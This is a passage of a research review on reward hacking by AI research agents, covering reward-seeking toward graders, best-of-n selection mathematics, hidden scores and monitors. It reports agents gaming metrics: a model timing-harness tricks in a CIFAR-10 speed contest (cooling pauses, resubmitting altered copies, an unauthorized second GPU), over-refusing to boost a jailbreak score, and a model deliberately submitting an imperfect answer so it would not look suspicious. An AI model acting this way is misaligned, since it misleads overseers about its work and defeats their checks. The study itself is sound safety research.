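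The records for that comparison probably exist. If each of the 60 runs tried about 100 methods, each group would have about 3,000 methods, and a 2.4% cheating rate would produce around 70 cases per group. That should be enough to detect a halving of the rate, unless a few runs account for most of the cases. A human idea seems unlikely to reduce the most common kind of cheating, though, because an agent can resubmit an expert's method as easily as its own.

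Changes to the metric had clearer effects than the human ideas did. One team optimized a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and on a third it left the model worse than before training. On one jailbreak benchmark, making the model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones was an effective way to raise the score. Methods that failed a separate check for this had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. An expert's idea would not remove the incentive to over-refuse, but with the separate check in place, over-refusing no longer helped.

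### Pushing agents away from familiar methods

Chen and colleagues also tried nearly the opposite of an anchor. In two runs, a language model with web search rated how surprising each proposed method would be to a researcher who knew the literature. Agents could train a model only with methods that scored above 60 out of 100. The winning methods from the ordinary runs had surprise ratings of 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, a habit of taking harmful actions for needless advantage.

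The researchers compared the scores with the models' behavior in simulated conversations, which the agents had not optimized for. On sycophancy, the requirement raised the best score from 23% to 34%, but the resulting model behaved worse in conversation than the one from the ordinary run, and barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the score stayed at 41% and the model behaved much better.

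For sycophancy, moving away from familiar methods raised the metric and harmed the held-out result, as the case for anchoring predicts. The power-seeking result suggests the opposite. Each finding comes from one constrained run, so they are inconclusive, and a bad held-out result could come from overfitting without deliberate cheating. But this design varies how far agents move from familiar research practice and checks a held-out result, so with more runs and an audit of each, it would test anchoring better than giving agents an idea they can abandon.

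### Human direction while building a benchmark

Li and colleagues varied how much direction people gave an agent building a benchmark for other research agents. The agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, wrote ten tasks and revised them over ten rounds. It aimed to make the tasks hard, so it did better when the models attempting them scored lower. It could have gamed this metric by writing impossible tasks. To prevent that, AI judges checked every version on five criteria, including correctness and feasibility, and the agent could not build on a version that failed any of them.

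In one setting, the agent had only general rules and chose its own topic. In a second, a person stated the benchmark's purpose in one sentence. In a third, a person wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material. The table shows how well four models did on the final tasks when the assigned topic was whether authors' replies to peer reviewers resolve the criticisms. The agent had received feedback only from the first two models.

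| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent chose the topic) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed, with selected sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

One sentence of direction made little difference for three of the four models, while detailed direction made the tasks much harder for all four. Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 took no part in the revisions, so the agent had not just found weaknesses specific to the two models that did. On a second topic, avoiding research ideas that have already failed, detailed direction again helped more than a single sentence, though Claude Opus 5 still scored 84.4.

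Advice during a run also helped. When an agent building a benchmark of faulty training code stopped making progress, Li and colleagues split the run in two after the fifth round. One copy continued alone. They told the other to set jobs that take hours, use complete source files, and grade by testing how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark scored 88.1 on the unaided copy's best benchmark and 64.2 on the guided copy's, which was harder.

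These are large effects on quality, but the study didn't count gaming at each level of direction. The benchmark built without direction failed the judges' checks more often, but two of the three faults that the paper describes in detail look like mistakes rather than gaming. Leaked answers and well-known textbook bugs made the tasks easier, which hurt the agent's own score. The third fault is more suspicious, because the agent cited a textbook chapter as a source when the file it had saved was a website's home page.

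Detailed direction alone did not make the score trustworthy. In the detailed run on replies to reviewers, the fifth version of the benchmark was the hardest so far, with a Muse Spark score of 47.4, but it failed the feasibility check. Without that check, the agent would have continued from a faulty benchmark because it had the best score. The judges were also Muse Spark, so they may have shared some of the agent's blind spots. The setting without direction was a single run on a different topic, so comparing it with the others is less reliable.

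### Training on judgments of research ideas

Training can also use experts' judgment as the outcome metric. Two studies trained models this way to propose research ideas. Neither study carried out the ideas, so the results cover the models' proposals but not how the models would behave if they could run experiments.

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers and three language models each rate 2,000 ideas. For each rater, they trained a reward model, then trained a small language model to write ideas that the reward model would score highly. This training had no KL penalty. Instead, an AI judge deducted points for problems such as false claims about earlier work or an infeasible plan. Another model rewrote every idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it, so that persuasive wording alone would not earn points.

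The study didn't audit gaming, but one comparison suggests that the learned ratings were easy to exploit. Gu and colleagues trained a version without the quality judge and had GPT-5.6 Terra, whose preferences the reward model had learned, compare its ideas with those of the full system. Terra preferred the full system in 69 of 76 pairs. A version that kept the quality judge but dropped the learned ratings did better, losing 51 of 76. So training on predictions of Terra's preferences without the quality judge produced ideas that Terra usually ranked below the full system's. But the quality judge may also have improved the ideas directly, and the researchers didn't compare the version without it to the untrained model, so we can't tell whether training had made the ideas worse.

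Terra is an AI model, and its judgment of ideas is a poor substitute for a person's. The reward model trained on one PhD researcher's ratings correctly ordered about 75% of the other researcher's pairs of ideas, nearly as many as the reward model trained on the other researcher's own ratings. Reward models trained on the AI raters correctly ordered only 46% to 67% of the two researchers' pairs, but they also received different input, which may explain part of the gap. The two researchers preferred ideas from their own trained models to GPT-4.1's in 36 of 60 comparisons, a margin that could easily be chance. They did not judge the version without the quality checks.

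In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations instead of individual ratings. They trained a judge on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The training included a weak KL penalty (beta of 0.03), which they did not vary. The larger of their two main judges improved from 69.7% to 82.7% accuracy. It also became better at predicting peer-review scores and online attention, so it may have learned to judge popularity as well as quality.

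Another model was then rewarded for ideas that the smaller judge preferred. Three other language models compared the results and chose the trained model's ideas over the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the reward came from a judge that had never trained on citations. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimizing for a language model's approval, and a smaller part came from what the judge had learned from researchers.

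The evaluation could not have exposed gaming of the judge, because the three evaluators predicted which of two ideas would receive more citations, just as the judge did in training. An idea that merely sounded influential could win with both the judge and the evaluators. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not reflect the ideas' real impact and suggest carrying out some of the ideas.

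## Whether gaming grows as agents are pushed harder

None of these studies increased the optimization pressure on a single agent step by step while keeping its anchor the same, so the evidence on whether anchors weaken under pressure comes mostly from agents without an explicit anchor. Pressure rises with longer training, more candidates tried, longer runs and more capable models. In each case, gaming can grow because the agent becomes more inclined to game or because it gets more chances. An anchor affects the agent's inclination to game but not the number of chances it gets.

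### More training

The evidence on whether gaming grows during training is mixed. Reinforcement learning raised gaming from almost none to over 96% in one of the number-puzzle models that Khalifa and colleagues studied. But Zhang's small models, trained without a KL penalty, earned about the same share of their rewards with wrong programs at the end of training as at the beginning.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a change that such counts can miss. A model may learn to aim for whatever earns reward from its grader, the program or model that scores its work. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, this model behaves just like an honest one. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a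 random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

They measured reward-seeking in OpenAI's reasoning model o3, using checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from different stages of a training run that built up its abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

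grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when only the grader prefers them) − (rate when only the users prefer them)

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preference, negative if it follows the users' preference, and near zero if it follows neither. Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's cancels the effect of merely reading about comprehensions. The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may treat this as a test. GPT-5.5 treated it as one and submitted the code the user would like.

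Across 14 programming evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, more strongly on some evaluations than on others. Similar gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation stayed comparatively flat, so the models had not just become more obedient to everyone.

The largest change came in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. In both versions of the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

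| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These rates don't show that training made the model break more promises. The documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. Both rates at the early checkpoint were well below the rate before fine-tuning, and the 87% at the late checkpoint was close to it. So both checkpoints ordinarily broke the promise fairly often, but they differed in how much their behavior depended on the grader.

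Reward-seeking is also different from gaming. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could hardcode the answers to its tests but does the work properly because it expects a grader to notice. That model is reward-seeking without gaming. Conversely, a simple game-playing agent that drives a boat in circles to collect points is gaming its score without any concept of a grader. The two tend to go together in models that game a lot. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to game, and its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a much smaller change in a second model trained to game, Kimi K2.5, which had also learned the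 gaming less thoroughly.

The o3 result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo's reinforcement learning was much lighter than o3's, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints of a single run, not runs with different anchors, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about anchoring. Still, it suggests a weakness that a larger beta may not fix. If the grader rewards the right behavior throughout training, a reward-seeker and an honest model write the same code and incur the same KL penalty on it. They would behave differently only later, on a research task whose metric has a loophole. A penalty that also covers the model's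 written reasoning could catch a model that writes about its grader, but a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

### Training on more varied tasks

The kind of training matters as well as the amount. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for predicting which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as trying to work out what the grader rewards.

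Suppose, for example, that a model makes 10,000 training attempts. If they cover ten tasks, each task gets 1,000 attempts, and the model can learn a separate trick for each. If they cover 1,000 tasks, each gets only ten attempts, which is probably too few to learn a trick for that task. But finding out what the grader checks helps on every task, so all 10,000 attempts can reinforce it in either case. Li, Pandey and Chen saw something similar in their multiplication experiment, where a wrong answer that was rewarded on every question spread more than wrong answers that were each rewarded on only one.

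In the toy model in the blog post *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking dominates after training even from a low starting probability, provided the training is varied enough. Each tenfold reduction in the starting probability can be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly fixed factor. If real training works this way, starting from a model that imitates honest experts lets training include more variety before reward-seeking takes over, but doesn't rule out reward-seeking.

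This is a problem for developers because adding tasks is also the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong behavior from a few tasks. More variety should weaken exploits that work in only one place, such as a memorized answer, but it may strengthen general habits, such as looking for the scoring script. The prediction is about training in general, and neither work tests it on a research agent with an anchor.

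During training, developers can have a monitor read the model's attempts and penalize any gaming it finds. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that this can teach a model to game in ways the monitor can't detect, so a monitor that works early in training may miss nearly all gaming later. Their alternative sends updates from detected gaming into a separate set of parameters, without changing the reward, and developers delete those parameters after training. This can prevent exploits that the monitor missed as well as those it caught. So far, they have tried this only with small models and simple monitors.

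### More candidates

An agent that never changes can still deliver more gamed results if it tries more candidates. Suppose it imitates experts perfectly, and the experts game their metric in 1% of attempts. In 150 independent attempts, the probability of at least one gamed result is

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

If gamed results score higher than honest ones, choosing the highest-scoring attempt yields a gamed result 78% of the time. Every attempt in this case comes from the reference policy itself, so the anchor is as strong as possible.

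Selection does move the delivered results away from the reference policy, and we can calculate how far. Give each possible result a rank u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and assume there are no ties. A single attempt is equally likely to land at any rank, while the best of n attempts lands at rank u with density n · uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected results:

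KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 150 attempts, the formula gives about 4.0 nats. This is an upper limit, because the divergence may be smaller if some results can tie. In the example, the rise in gaming from 1% to 78% accounts for 3.1 of those nats. That would fit easily within the 10-nat budget under which Cohen and colleagues' teacher still fell partly silent.

Picking the best of n attempts makes any result at most n times as likely as it is in a single attempt, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction 1/n. With 150 attempts and a 1% gaming rate, this limits the chance of picking a gamed result only to 150%, which gives no protection. The experts would have to game less than once in about 2,900 attempts to keep the probability of any gamed result in 150 attempts below 5%.

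A quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth of results avoids most of this problem. The table gives the probability of delivering a gamed result if gaming always scores highest.

| Attempts | Pick the best | Pick at random from the top tenth | KL limit for picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 1.4 nats |
| 50 | 39% | 10% | 2.9 nats |
| 150 | 78% | 10% | 4.0 nats |
| 500 | 99% | 10% | 5.2 nats |

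The top tenth of 150 attempts contains 15 results, of which 1.5 are gamed on average. But the developers will usually pass over the best honest result too. Extra attempts also stop bringing much improvement, because the top tenth of 500 attempts is about as good as the top tenth of 150.

The 78% figure holds only if gaming scores highest, which it doesn't always do. If gamed and honest successes tie, selection keeps them in their original proportion. In Anthropic's August study, monitors flagged 2.4% of the methods as cheating. A random draw would put about 0.7 flagged methods in the 30 top-three places across ten leaderboards, and the actual number was one. Selection by score therefore doesn't seem to have favored the cheating that the monitors caught. Most of it was resubmission in the hope of a luckier score, which adds little to a method that wasn't near the top already.

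A real agent's attempts aren't independent either. Gaming may depend mostly on the project. If an agent games throughout one project in a hundred and never in the others, the risk for a given project is still 1% after 150 attempts. But if an agent always builds on its best result, as the starting version of Weco's agent did, one gamed result can spoil the rest of the run.

### Longer runs

Longer runs also give an agent more chances to start gaming. If the chance is a constant 1% each hour, the agent will start gaming in 38% of 48-hour runs. A speed contest in July 2026 suggests that the chance may also rise late in a run.

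Researchers had AI models train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, as fast as possible on one GPU. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each got five runs of 100 million tokens. Fable started from the record-holding program, which took 1.98 seconds. The other two couldn't improve on it, so they started from an older program that took 2.59 seconds.

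By the end, the evaluation harness showed an average gain of 22.0% for Fable. The researchers then removed the gaming from its best run and timed the program 200 times. It took 1.828 seconds, a gain of 7.6%. This remaining gain was real and came from training on shrunken images before full-size ones, a familiar technique in other image contests that earlier record programs for this one had not used.

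Comparing 22.0% with 7.6% somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the first figure is an average over five runs, the second comes from one, and the harness timed programs slightly differently during the runs. In one run, the agent started using a second GPU and then reported a time of 1.14 seconds, which probably raised the average considerably. In the best run, Fable reported a gain of 13.7% after using half its tokens, still nearly twice the 7.6% left after the audit.

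At that halfway point, Fable declared its work complete, then received an automatic message to keep improving its program. It noticed that the first of several timed trials was always the fastest, apparently because the GPU was cooler, and added a 60-second pause before each trial, outside the timed part, which saved about 9 milliseconds. In another run, a message to continue led to some 60 rounds of resubmitting work in the hope of getting a faster machine. The harness pooled the times of identical programs, which should have made resubmission pointless, but one agent made trivial changes to each copy so that it counted as new. The switch to a second GPU also came directly after a message to continue.

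Some of the gaming began before the agent ran out of ideas. In the best run, Fable had already moved the preparation of its training images out of the timed part, which saved about 62 milliseconds, far more than the pause. Fable seems to have considered this legitimate, although the original program did the same work in the timed part. It was more open about the later tricks and used the word "genuine" only for changes that made training itself faster.

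Gaming can therefore make up a larger share of an agent's successes late in a run, even if its tendency to game stays the same, because honest improvements get harder to find. This may have happened in the PostTrainBench runs. Arcadia's backdoor agents switched to harder tests of their own, but only after they reached the top score. A speed contest has no top score, since any further speedup improves the result.

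Fable started from an existing record program, but nothing kept it close to expert behavior after that, so the contest can't show how well such a constraint works over a long run. Imitation might be least reliable after the point where an expert would have stopped, because records of experts' work mostly end there and an agent told to continue has few examples to follow. Letting the agent stop when it thinks it has finished would be an easy precaution, and researchers could test it by running the same contest with and without the automatic messages.

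### More capable models

All three models in the contest tried to change what the harness measured, but Fable, the most capable, did so more persistently and ingeniously. Its greater capability could explain this, but so could its harder task. Fable started from a much better program with little left to tune, while the other two models started from a slower program and got most of their measured gains by shortening the training schedule. To separate the effects of capability and difficulty, the researchers would need to start all three models from the same program, or from programs that leave each similar room for improvement.

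Hu and colleagues remark that gaming has become more sophisticated and varied as models have become more capable, but more capable models don't necessarily game more often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, compares Claude Mythos Preview with the older Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that had no honest solution. The table shows how often each model gamed these tasks.

| Impossible task | Instruction against gaming | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
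|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model gamed less in every comparison, and it also responded better to being told not to. On programming tasks, the instruction cut its gaming by almost half, compared with a sixth for Opus 4.6. These results show that a developer can release a more capable model that games less on the same test, but not that capability reduces gaming, because the two models also differ in their training.

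A lower rate of gaming can also hide worse cases. Højmark and colleagues recount an episode from Anthropic's documentation of Mythos in which a model got unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A check for scores that are too good would miss this, as would CUDA-L1's check for sudden jumps. The mixed results from PostTrainBench also don't settle whether gaming grows as agents are pushed harder.

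None of these comparisons varied an anchor. A more capable model would probably be harder to restrain with one, and an anchor may have seemed to work on a weaker model only because that model never found the exploit.

### When the pressure is on a hidden score

The clearest case of gaming falling under stronger selection is Weco's research agent, which gamed less on new kernel tasks after its system had selected rewrites by a private score. This fits the evidence from training and candidate selection. Stronger selection makes gaming more common when gamed results beat honest ones on the score used to select, and less common when a hidden score ranks honest results higher. In the 150-attempt example, suppose a hidden test scores every gamed result below any honest success. Picking the result with the best hidden score then never delivers a gamed one, as long as the imitator produces at least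 one honest success, and extra attempts make that more likely. This gain doesn't depend on an anchor, though an agent that rarely produced honest successes would still need a fallback other than its best gamed attempt.

A hidden score stays useful only while the agent can't optimize for it. One of Arcadia's agents optimized directly for the held-out score, which it could see after every submission. Training against a monitor creates the same problem more slowly, because each penalty reveals something about what the monitor detects. Weco's selection ran for only 99 rewrites, and its effect on gaming might have weakened over thousands.

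Hidden scores also can't reveal gaming that produces a real improvement in the wrong thing, such as the shortcut that bypassed the weak teacher in Anthropic's April study. Stronger selection for held-out accuracy would probably have favored that shortcut.
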